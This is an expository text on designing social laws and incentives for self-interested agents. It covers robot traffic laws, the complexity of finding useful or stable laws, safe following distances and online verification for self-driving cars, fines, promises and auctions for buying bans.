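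Another way out exists when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose the factories' favourite daily limits on waste are 10, 20 and 40 tonnes, and the government adopts the middle answer, 20. The factory that wants 40 gains nothing by saying 100, because the middle answer is still 20. It could change the result only by naming a figure below 20, which would move the limit further from what it wants. Moulin showed in 1980 that median rules of this kind are strategy-proof. But the answers show only what the factories want. If the river can absorb just 15 tonnes a day, honest answers still produce a limit of 20, which is high enough to kill the fish.

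Payments offer another way around the problem, because they let the authority assume that every agent prefers more money to less. For some decisions, it can then set charges that make honesty a dominant strategy.

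## What agents must be able to perceive to follow a safe rule

A factory needs only a calendar to obey L1, which bars each factory from dumping on one day in the cycle. A rule that depended on what the others had dumped that day would give the factories more freedom, but they would have to watch one another to follow it. Robots and drivers constantly face this problem, because they choose again every moment and whether a move is safe depends on who else is nearby. They also have somewhere to go, so the law must let them move.

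### Robots on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz calculated how much robots on an n by n grid gain from sensing. At each step, a robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay, and robots collide if they are in the same cell. Robots receive new destinations at random times. Moving one cell normally takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is greater than 1.

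Traffic Law 1 is for robots that can't detect each other at all. It sends them round a single circuit that visits every cell and requires them to keep moving. They go up the right-hand column, left along the top row, and then wind back down through the rest of the grid, right along one row and left along the next. They all move at the same pace, so no robot catches up with another. Every robot will reach its destination, but one whose destination is the cell just behind it needs n² − 1 steps.

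Traffic Law 2 assumes that each robot can see whether there are robots in the eight cells around it. The law lays a coarse grid of main roads over the original grid. The squares between the roads are 2m cells wide, where m is the number of robots.

- The main roads are one-way. Rows alternate between right and left, and columns between down and up.
- A robot one step from a junction waits if another robot got that close first. If they arrive together, the one on the column has priority.
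- A robot may change between rows and columns only a few times before it turns off into the square that contains its destination.
- All robots enter a square at the same point and wait there once for a fixed time. Each then takes a route of exactly 4m − 2 steps to a common end point, which it can choose so as to pass through its destination.
- Otherwise, a robot may stop only if the one in front isn't moving.

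Inside a square, the robot that entered first is always closer to the end point, so two robots there can't meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that Law 2 prevents all collisions. They also prove that a robot that would need t steps alone can reach its destination in t + 2n steps, plus a term that grows more slowly than n. The proof assumes that the number of robots grows no faster than √n.

Most of the delay comes from the wait inside the square, which gives the robots ahead time to finish. A robot can switch off its engine and sensors while it waits, so on long trips it uses hardly more energy than it would alone. If restarting takes little energy, the designer can drop the wait, which gives Traffic Law 3, under which a trip takes about ct steps.

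Law 2 relies on sensors, but Shoham and Tennenholtz also describe a Traffic Law 5 that needs none. Every robot starts its lap next to the bottom right corner and goes to the top left corner by any shortest route that stays out of the top row. It then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column. Robots crossing the grid can't collide because no two are ever at the same distance from the start, as under Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's grid law. A lap takes 4n − 4 steps, and a robot can plan it to include any one cell.

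The table gives approximate times on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells for a destination 1,000 steps away, with c = 1.5.

| Law | What a robot can see | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | nothing | up to 999,999 |
| Law 5 | nothing | up to 3,996 from the start of a lap |
| Law 2 | the next cell | about 3,000 |
| Law 3 | the next cell | about 1,500 |

So most of the improvement on Law 1 comes from a better circuit, and Law 5 even works for more robots than Law 2 does. Sensors give the robots more freedom of movement. Under Law 5, a robot with two destinations that don't lie on one route has to go round twice, and it can't pause on the way. Robots that can see the next cell are just as safe, and they can take more direct routes and give way where their paths cross. They can also stop behind a robot that has broken down, whereas a blind robot would run into it.

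Sensors don't help much without a good rule for using them. The robots could take turns, each moving if its next cell was free, but Shoham and Tennenholtz rejected this rule because some robots might be blocked and, with m robots, trips would take about m times as long.

### Laws that let agents reach their goals

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, whether a ban applies depends on the agent's own state, so that state must include anything the agent needs to notice about other agents. "Don't enter an occupied cell" can't be a law for Law 1's robots, because their state contains only their own position.

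A law is useful here if it lets agents get from any focal state to any other. Finding a useful law, or establishing that there is none, is NP-complete in the number of states. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each clause becomes a step along a chain of states. At the step for this clause, the agent can try the actions "x", "y" and "not z", but "x" moves it forward only if the law bans "not x", and likewise for the others. A law that gets the agent to the end of the chain therefore gives a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

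With n now standing for the number of states, Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for conditions that make the search easier. Limiting the number of possible transitions from each state to the order of log n isn't enough by itself. The search becomes polynomial if three more conditions hold:

1. There are at most a fixed number of focal states.
2. Between any two of them, some lawful plan passes through the same sequence of states whatever the others do.
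3. That plan takes at most the order of log n / log log n steps.

If the designer drops any of the three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit in the third condition keeps the number of possible paths manageable. With a million states, and ignoring constant factors, it allows 20 transitions from each state and plans of four or five steps, or about a million paths to check. Four or five steps are enough for a robot to pick something up and turn round, but not to cross a warehouse.

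A designer can also make the search polynomial by dividing each agent's state into a few independent parts, such as a robot's location, its orientation and the position of its arm. This works if each part has only a few possible values and only a few laws affect it.

Wiebe van der Hoek, Mark Roberts and Michael Wooldridge (2007) extended the approach to a much wider range of goals. They express a law's goal in alternating-time temporal logic, a language for describing what groups of agents can bring about over time. Its basic statements have the form "this group has a strategy that will make something true, at some point or forever, whatever everyone else does". This applies the previous section's idea of effectiveness to many steps instead of one.

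In their example, two trains run on separate loops that share a narrow tunnel. A designer could require that the trains never be in the tunnel together and that each can always get through eventually, whatever the other lawfully does. Stopping both trains would meet the first requirement but not the second. If the designer has a complete list of states, checking whether a given law achieves the goal takes polynomial time. Deciding whether any law does is NP-complete, so the richer language makes the general problem no harder than Shoham and Tennenholtz's.

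The standard version of this logic assumes that every agent knows the state of the whole system. Train drivers can obey "wait if the other train is in the tunnel" only if they can see into the tunnel or have a working signal. Like Bob with his two straws, an agent may have a winning strategy without knowing which of its strategies wins.

### A safe following distance

No driver on a real road can rule out every accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car in the middle of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, and could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They therefore designed their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), to ensure only that a self-driving car never causes an accident.

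RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The simplest gives the distance that a car must keep from the one in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here vᵣ is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

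Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 20 m, plus 1 m because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 22 m/s and needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The car starts at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes too short, braking either restores the safe distance or stops the car without a collision.

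The rear car doesn't have to predict whether the front driver is about to brake, because the distance is enough for the hardest braking allowed. But it does have to know the front car's speed and its own braking ability, and it needs a limit on the front car's braking. The distance is quite sensitive to these numbers:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| none | 56.5 m |
| response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
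| response time of 1.5 s | 73.4 m |
| own braking at least 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| own braking at least 2 m/s² | 117.0 m |
| front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| front car may stop dead | 81.5 m |

As with the robots, quicker perception gives a driver more freedom at the same level of safety. Cutting the response time by half a second lets the car follow 16 m closer. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that offload some of their computing to remote machines. A slow network lengthens such a car's response time, so the car must keep a greater following distance.

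Nobody can see how hard the car in front is able to brake, so someone has to choose B. A high value makes the guarantee more reliable but spreads traffic out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set B and the other limits. RSS also forbids the front car to brake harder than B, so the driver behind can rely on that limit. On the river, L2 similarly makes some of factory c's days safe by restricting a and b.

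A car on a motorway has to respond to several others at once. It works out what RSS requires for each one separately and obeys the strictest requirement. This works because the requirements never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car with another braking in front of it could not obey both rules.

The full model covers sideways distances, junctions, pedestrians and car parks. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. At a junction, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in its path if it has room. If all road users follow the rules and stay within the limits, there are no collisions.

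### What drivers can't see

Suppose a building hides the main road from a driver who wants to join it. If the driver assumed that a hidden car might be coming at any speed, they would never pull out. RSS lets the driver assume instead that hidden cars stay below a certain speed, which can depend on who has priority. The driver must then approach slowly enough to be safe from any car within that limit. Similarly, a driver passing a parked bus may assume that nobody will dash out from behind it faster than a set speed.

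The car in front can also block a driver's view of the road ahead. If a stationary car might be just beyond it, a driver travelling at 30 m/s who can brake at 10 m/s² needs a gap of 30²/20 = 45 m, even with an instant reaction. Drivers on motorways often keep much less. RSS lets them assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it.

This assumption can leave an accident with no clear culprit. If the car in front swerves round the stationary car at the last moment, the driver behind may hit the stationary car despite obeying the rules. The driver who swerved broke the rules but didn't hit anyone, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it isn't clear whether that driver is to blame. Under Shi and Naumov's definition, the driver who swerved is legally responsible.

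### Checking each plan against everything others may do

RSS needs separate definitions for motorways, junctions and car parks. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) describes a more general method, in which software checks each of the car's plans while the car is driving.

The software calculates everywhere each nearby road user could lawfully be over the next few seconds. It assumes that vehicles don't reverse in their lane, accelerate beyond a set speed or move into a lane going the other way. It also assumes a maximum acceleration, set in the tests at 8 m/s² for vehicles and 0.6 m/s² for pedestrians. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that road user alone.

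The car's ordinary planner proposes a route. The software takes the first part of it and adds an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as a swerve onto the hard shoulder. It then checks that the car can't be anywhere another road user might be at the same moment, allowing for errors in the car's own steering and measurements. The car follows the route only if it passes this check. Before the car reaches the point where the manoeuvre would begin, the software looks for a new manoeuvre. If it can't find one, the car carries out the old manoeuvre, which is still safe because the earlier check covered everything other road users could lawfully do.

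The checks can't extend far into the future. If acceleration and braking are limited to 8 m/s², a fast car could after three seconds be up to 36 m ahead of or behind where its present speed would take it. Over longer periods, the possible positions would soon fill the whole road, so Pek and colleagues verify only the start of a journey plan and the emergency manoeuvre, and leave the rest for later cycles.

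Pek's thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), calls this kind of guarantee "legal safety". Like the RSS guarantee, it doesn't depend on guessing what a driver will do. The two differ mainly in the work the designer has to do. RSS gives regulators a formula they can read and check by hand. Online verification takes far more computing, but it can handle an unfamiliar junction without a new formula. It also works with any planner, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

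Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested an earlier version in drives at Carnegie Mellon University. *The accident preventers* (2020), an article from the Technical University of Munich, reports that the later software prevented accidents without making the car drive worse in simulations based on traffic recorded in the city. The software looked three to six seconds ahead. These are the developers' own results, and in a simulation the software has more reliable information about where everyone is than it would on a wet night.

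Neither approach guarantees that the car makes progress, since a parked car passes every check. In that respect, both are weaker than Shoham and Tennenholtz's useful laws. Researchers have since extended RSS with rules that also guarantee that the car achieves a goal, such as pulling over safely.

### Brakes, ice and faulty sensors

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a case the RSS formula doesn't cover. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but they might collide before that. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s comes up behind one doing 20 m/s, and both brake at once, the rear car at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The rear car needs 56.25 m to stop and the front car needs 50 m, so a gap of 6.25 m seems enough. But the rear car gains 12.5 m on the front car before their speeds match, so it hits the front car while both are still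 moving.

The original proof avoids this by assuming that b is less than B. A designer who lowers B to follow a front car with poor brakes more closely could run into the problem. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula for such cases.

Uncertainty about the inputs is harder to fix. A front car may have better brakes or tyres than the regulator assumed, and on some surfaces there is no firm upper limit to tyre grip. The rear car's braking ability is also uncertain, because puddles, cold tyres and overheated brakes all reduce it. In the table above, halving b from 4 to 2 m/s² more than doubles the safe distance. Slopes and bends also change how quickly a car can stop, and conditions can change halfway through braking, as when two cars keeping the correct distance for dry tarmac meet a patch of ice.

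A designer could set every limit for the worst conditions, but a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill would be of little use on a dry, level road. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories and proving safety separately within each, using fixed limits. The only remaining uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly recognised the category it is in.

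Sensors can also miss things. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one death from sensing errors per billion hours of driving, and propose redundant systems to achieve it. If two systems fail independently, each about once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test a single system against recorded driving on the scale of 30,000 hours. But the calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, and fog or glare could make both fail at once.

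Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes another approach, perception contracts, developed by Sayan Mitra and colleagues. A contract specifies how far the car's perception of its surroundings may differ from reality. The researchers prove that the car is safe as long as the error stays within those limits, then estimate statistically how often a given neural network meets them.

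### Standards and recent evidence

Counting crashes in test driving is an impractical way to show that autonomous cars are safe enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human death rate at about one per million hours of driving and want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that by testing would take roughly 30 billion miles, and a change to the software would mean starting again. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, still gives the enormous mileage required as a reason for using simulation and formal proofs.

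Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car using RSS will never cause an accident, which is true only if the sensors and the limits are right. It also gives the company's forecast that such cars would be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than human drivers. A participant in an online discussion of RSS, *proveably safe self driving cars*, suggested the more accurate phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions".

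Regulators haven't settled those assumptions the way Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped. The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, but doesn't set their values. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, compares those systems with a competent and careful human driver.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a model of that careful driver to decide who is at fault in simulated crashes. It reruns each crash with the other car's movements unchanged and the model controlling the tested car's speed. If the model avoids the crash, the tested car should have avoided it too. This is close to counterfactual responsibility, but it compares the tested car's behavior with what a careful driver would have done rather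 than the best anyone could have done. The study uses RSS only as an extra check, partly because RSS switches abruptly from "safe" to "unsafe" while real drivers brake gradually.

A rule about distances doesn't help a car avoid a cyclist it hasn't noticed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found, in a mathematical model of junctions, that the chance of overlooking a hazard significantly affected the car's safety.

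Cars can share what they see by radio, but that isn't enough by itself. *CoSafe* (2026) tested a safety layer that works alongside existing driving systems in mixed traffic. The layer reduced safety violations on a driving benchmark by 87.8 percent overall. Two of the systems could already use radio messages from other cars to detect hazards beyond their line of sight, and the layer still improved their driving scores by 35 and 14 percent.

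## Why self-interested agents would obey

Factory c needs only a calendar to work out that L1 bars it from dumping on day 3, but it still needs a reason to obey. L1 protects the fish if the factories obey it, regardless of their goals, but whether they obey depends on those goals.

In the earlier example, dumping on day 3 saves a factory 1 and dead fish cost it 5. L1 allows a and b to dump that day, and both will if they expect c to obey. If c dumps too, the fish die and c gets 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 0 for obeying, so it would rather obey. But if the saving is 6, c gets 6 − 5 = 1 by dumping, so it would rather dump. All three factories then dump on day 3 and kill the fish, even though L1 is still a useful law.

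In *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani (2011) distinguish two ways to enforce a norm. Regimentation makes violations impossible, while sanctions penalize them. If the government can lock c's outflow valve on day 3, it can ignore c's preferences. In *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, Bench-Capon remarks that work on software agents relies heavily on this kind of prevention, which is natural when the designer also runs the system. A government that can't lock the valve has to make obedience worthwhile for c.

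### How large a fine has to be

Suppose inspectors catch a breach with probability p, and the culprit then pays a fine F. A breach costs pF on average, so it doesn't pay if

pF ≥ G,

where G is the most that any agent can gain by a breach. The gain is the payoff from a banned action minus the payoff from a lawful one, when the other agents obey and act the same way in both cases.

With a saving of 6, factory c gains 1 by dumping on day 3 if a and b are both there, and 6 if they aren't. The other two gain nothing from a breach, because L1 already lets them use the best day. So G is 6, and if the inspectors catch one breach in five, the fine must be at least 30. (At exactly 30, c might be indifferent, so a careful government would add a little.)

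The government doesn't have to know these figures exactly. If it is sure only that no factory saves more than 10 by choosing one day over another, and that the inspectors catch at least one breach in ten, a fine of 100 is enough. It needn't know which day each factory prefers or how each one predicts the others. It can also ignore how much they mind about the fish. Nobody kills the fish while everyone obeys a useful law, so a breach can only make things worse for them, and a factory that minds has less to gain. (A factory whose owner also runs a fish farm might have more.)

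This is much less than a full account of the factories' preferences, but more than L1 required when obedience was assumed. The condition also treats a one-in-five chance of losing 30 as equal to a certain loss of 6. A manager who dislikes risk will obey at a smaller expected loss, while one who likes risk may disobey even when the condition is met.

Inspectors can also fine an obedient factory by mistake. If this happens with probability e, obeying costs the factory eF on average, and the condition becomes (p − e)F ≥ G. With p = 0.2 and e = 0.05, the smallest sufficient fine rises from 30 to 40. If inspectors are no more likely to fine a disobedient factory than an obedient one, no fine is large enough.

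### Where fines stop working

A factory can't pay more than it owns. If factory c owns 20 and has a 0.2 chance of being caught, its expected penalty can't exceed 0.2 × 20 = 4, even if the fine is a million. For the expected penalty to offset a gain of 6, the government has to catch at least 6/20, or 30%, of breaches. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, studies the same problem with damages, where someone who causes harm h and owns only y pays the smaller of the two.

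Fines also fail when breaches are too hard to observe. If factory c uses a storm drain at night and inspectors notice one time in a thousand, the fine has to be 6,000, which c may not have. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby streams. Measuring what seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible, but an inspector can easily see whether a mine has installed particular anti-pollution equipment. An authority may therefore do better to ban mining without the equipment than to ban the pollution itself, though it then has to know that the equipment works.

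A factory that faces a fine of 100 will pay an inspector up to 100 not to report a violation, so raising the fine to make up for poor detection also makes bribery more attractive. The inspectors are agents with preferences too, so Hurwicz's question about who will guard the guardians applies to them.

### Laws that cautious agents keep by themselves

The government would not have to pay for inspectors if it found a law that nobody wanted to break. Tennenholtz set out to characterise such laws for cautious agents, who choose the action with the best guaranteed payoff. Each agent knows which actions the others can take but may know only its own payoffs, while the designer has to know everyone's.

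He considers two agents and a designer who wants to guarantee each of them a payoff of at least t. He calls a law "useful" if it leaves each agent a lawful action that guarantees t when the other obeys. "Useful" here does not mean that the law prevents a prohibited outcome. A useful law is quasi-stable if no banned action guarantees an agent more than its best lawful action does when the other obeys. It is stable if all of an agent's lawful actions also guarantee it the same amount.

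The same test works for three factories. With a saving of 1, dumping on day 3 could leave c with −4, while its lawful days guarantee it 0. A cautious c therefore obeys L1, and so do a and b, which can lawfully guarantee themselves 1. L1 is quasi-stable here but not stable, because day 2 guarantees a only 0. With a saving of 6, dumping on day 3 guarantees c at least 1, so c breaks the law.

Tennenholtz calls a law a convention if it allows each agent exactly one action. His main result is that a looser law can be stable even when no convention is. In his example, both agents can choose A, B, C or D, and the designer wants each to get a payoff of at least 1. The table gives payoffs for agent 2 that fit his description.

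| Agent 2's action | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

If a convention requires agent 1 to play A, agent 2 does better with D. If it requires agent 1 to play B, agent 2 does better with C. Suppose instead that the law bans C and D for both agents and lets each choose between A and B. Because agent 1 is free to choose, agent 2 can't tell which action it will pick. Agent 2 might get 0 from either C or D, so if it is cautious, it plays A or B and gets 1. Agent 1 has a similar reason to obey, since the law also leaves agent 2 free to choose.

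This argument relies heavily on the agents being cautious. An agent that cares about its average payoff will estimate how likely agent 1 is to play A. Unless it thinks A and B are equally likely, either C or D has an expected payoff above 1, so the agent breaks the law. Tennenholtz shows that the result also holds for agents who minimise their greatest possible regret, the gap between what they get and what they could have got had they known the other's choice. Agent 2's regret is at most 1 if it plays A but can reach 2 if it plays C. Still, the designer has to know which of these decision rules the agents follow, so the guarantee no longer covers every way they might act.

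Some games have no stable law. Suppose each of two agents chooses A or B, one wants to match and the other wants to differ, and all the payoffs are different numbers. A convention selects one action for each agent, and whichever pair it selects, one agent wants to switch. If the law instead gives an agent a choice, one of its lawful actions guarantees a higher payoff than the other, so the law isn't stable.

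Finding a stable law is NP-complete. Tennenholtz proves this with a game built from a 3-SAT problem. Each clause has seven actions, one for each way of making it true, and an eighth that tempts agents to break the law. The temptation disappears only if the law lets the other agent choose one of that clause's seven actions. A stable law must therefore permit one of the seven for every clause, and the permitted actions must be consistent with each other, so together they solve the 3-SAT problem. If one agent has n actions and the other only about log n, the search takes polynomial time, because the designer can try every possible set of bans on the second agent.

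### Norms for agents whose preferences are known

When agents wouldn't keep a law on their own, the designer can add sanctions and work out in advance whether they will be enough. Bulling and Dastani's *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* models an environment with norms and sanctions, and uses ideas from mechanism design to check whether the norms bring about a given behaviour when agents follow their own preferences. Their *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016) develops the approach further and provides a language for writing such environments as executable programs.

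A designer who knows the agents' preferences can use fewer bans. Suppose the government knows that day 3 saves each factory only 1, which gives the river game the six equilibria described earlier. It bans only c from day 3 and reliably fines it 2 for a breach. In two of the six equilibria, a and b use day 3 while c uses day 1 or day 2, and these remain equilibria. In the other four, c uses day 3 and now gets 1 − 2 = −1. It would do better by moving to a free day, so these four are no longer equilibria.

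L1 requires two more bans, but if the factories obey it, it works without an equilibrium or the correct figure for the saving. With the fine, a mistake can kill the fish. If dumping on day 3 actually saves each factory 8, the fine of 2 is too small to stop them. All three dump that day, c still gains 8 − 5 − 2 = 1 after the fine, and the fish die.

This work differs from ordinary mechanism design mainly in assuming that preferences are public, according to Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*. That assumption suits a company running several of its own programs better than a government dealing with independent factories.

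### Promises that cost nothing

Fines require the power to collect them. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an "interested party" who can't collect fines, ban actions or change the rules, and can only promise to pay the agents if certain profiles occur. The promises work if the agents believe them and the interested party can see what the agents did.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. An agent gets 6 if it uses the fast provider alone and 4 if it uses the slow one alone. If both choose the same provider, each gets half that provider's amount. The interested party wants them to choose different ones. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and promises agent 2 the same if both choose slow. The table lists agent 1's payoff first and includes the promised payments.

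| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Fast is now dominant for agent 1, since 13 beats 4 and 6 beats 2. Slow is dominant for agent 2, since 4 beats 3 and 12 beats 6. So agent 1 chooses fast, agent 2 chooses slow, and the interested party pays nothing.

The trick works because the pair was already an equilibrium. Each agent wanted to play its part if the other did, and the promises only removed the worry that the other might not. For any profile z, Monderer and Tennenholtz work out the smallest amount that the interested party has to pay in the end:

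k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

Here Uᵢ is agent i's original payoff, x ranges over its actions, and z₋ᵢ is what the others do in z. The formula adds up what each agent could gain by deviating from z while the others stay. The interested party must actually pay this total, but it can promise any amount for other profiles because they won't occur. The price is therefore zero exactly when z is an equilibrium. Getting both agents to share the fast provider would cost 2, since each could gain 1 by moving to the slow one. Getting both to share the slow one would cost 8.

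The river government could try the same thing. With a saving of 1, it is an equilibrium for a and b to dump on day 3 and c on day 1, so the government could bring this about with suitable promises, without paying anything or imposing bans. With a saving of 8, factory c could gain 8 − 5 = 3 by also dumping on day 3, so the government would have to pay it 3 every cycle.

The agents only have to avoid dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. That is a weaker assumption than equilibrium play. But the interested party must know the payoffs well enough to set the promises, and have enough money to pay if an agent makes a mistake. The agents might also collude. If both agents in the example choose fast, they collect 16 together instead of 10, and agent 1 can afford to share its bonus with agent 2. When payoffs are private, promises generally cost something.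 Even when payoffs are known, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard if the interested party would accept any of several strategy profiles.

### Buying the bans

When only the agents know how much they would lose from a ban, the designer could ask them, but an agent that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate. Wu, Huang and Wang design an auction that removes this reason. The designer pays agents to accept bans, and each agent bids the price at which it would give up an action.

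The system moves between states, and in each state the agents choose actions simultaneously. The designer lists properties that the system should have, written in the same logic of strategic ability that van der Hoek and colleagues used, and gives each a value. A law is worth the total value of the properties it secures. Agent i loses cᵢ for each action the law forbids it, and only agent i knows cᵢ. The designer wants to maximize profit, which is the value of the law minus the payments.

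Their example has two agents that share a storage device, and the system fails if both write to it at once. Avoiding failure is worth 30, and other properties, such as an agent being able to write when it is in control, are worth between 4 and 12. Agent 1 loses 10 per ban and agent 2 loses 15. If the designer knew these costs and paid exactly those amounts, some possible laws would compare as follows.

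| Law | Value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither agent may write while the other is in control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| The same, and an agent in control must write | 106 | 50 | 56 |
| Three bans on agent 1 and none on agent 2 | 86 | 30 | 56 |

The third law has the highest value but isn't worth its extra bans.

When costs are private, the designer relies on a common prior, meaning that everyone knows the probability distribution of each agent's cost, and on the costs being independent. The auction replaces each bid x with a "virtual cost" x + F(x)/f(x), where f is the density of the distribution and F(x) is the probability of a cost below x. The extra term accounts for what the designer must overpay to keep agents honest. The auction then chooses the law with the greatest value after subtracting virtual costs. For each ban, it pays the agent the highest bid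 at which it would still have bought that ban.

Suppose each cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, so that a cost of x has a virtual cost of 2x, and that the designer considers only the eight laws that Wu and colleagues evaluate. With honest bids of 10 and 15, the second law in the table scores 90 − 20 − 30 = 40, the highest of the eight. Agent 1 could have bid up to 14 before "no bans" won instead, so it receives 14. Agent 2 could have bid up to 19, so it receives 19. The designer's profit is 90 − 14 − 19 = 57, compared with 90 − 10 − 15 = 65 if it had known the costs.

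Agent 1 can't improve on this by lying. A bid of 12 brings the same 14, and a bid of 15 loses the sale. If it bids 5, the auction selects the law with three bans on agent 1 and pays it 27, which is less than the 30 the bans cost it. Honesty is a dominant strategy here, and an honest agent never loses by taking part. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the designer can pay the agents and their preferences differ only in a single number.

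The payments make honesty the agents' best choice whatever the true distribution is, provided the virtual costs rise with the bids. A wrong prior may lead the designer to buy the wrong law or pay too much for it, but it doesn't give the agents a reason to lie.

The assumption that all of an agent's bans have the same cost is harder to accept. Factory c loses its saving if day 3 is banned, but loses nothing if day 1 is banned. Wu and colleagues defend the assumption for agents that find it hard to estimate a separate cost for each action and can give only a rough average.

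Choosing the best law is FP^NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions in NP. Wu and colleagues translate the choice into an integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. Calculating the payments requires solving several more of these programs.

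*Mechanism Design for Social Law Synthesis under Incomplete Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) had earlier proposed an auction that does not need the prior. The auction chooses the law that meets a fixed objective at the greatest net benefit to the agents, and pays each agent according to its effect on the others. It works only if, for every agent, there is an effective law that leaves that agent unaffected. The three factories meet this condition, since the government can protect the fish by restricting any two of them. If factory a could also kill the fish on its own by dumping mercury, every effective law would have to ban this, and a could demand any price. Even when the condition is met, the total payments can be several times the benefit of the law.

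Both auctions still need inspectors, because an agent that has already been paid gains by breaking the ban. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimal Social Laws for Strategical Agents via Bayesian Mechanism Design*, treat obedience as voluntary because each agent receives at least what the ban costs it. The designer could pay only the agents it hasn't caught breaking the ban. If it catches cheaters with probability p, agent 1 gets 14 − 10 = 4 by obeying and 14(1 − p) on average by cheating, so it obeys if p is at least 10/14, or about 71%. For agent 2, the threshold is 15/19, or about 79%. If the designer also fined cheaters, lower detection rates would be enough.

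### Bans, taxes and liability

A government can also let the factories dump and charge them for it, either through a tax in advance or through damages after the fish have died. It needs to know different things to set a legal restriction, a tax or damages.

| | What the authority must know | When it does better |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | which outcomes are harmful, and enough about gains and detection to secure obedience | slightly too much of the activity does great damage, or the culprits couldn't pay for it |
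| Tax | roughly what the activity is worth to agents and what damage it does | damage rises steadily, and agents' costs differ widely |
| Liability | who caused the harm and how large it was, once it has happened | agents know their own risks best, can pay and can't escape being sued |

Economists often favour taxes because a tax seems to need less information. Weitzman denies this, because naming the right price takes exactly the same information as naming the right quantity. The difference lies in what happens when the authority is wrong. Let q be the amount of waste that a factory removes, with benefit B(q) and cost C(q). If σ² is the variance of the authority's error about the marginal cost, a tax does better than a fixed quantity by approximately

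Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises. B″ is negative, because each additional tonne brings less benefit than the last. The tax is better if the marginal cost rises faster than the marginal benefit falls, and the fixed quantity is better if it rises more slowly.

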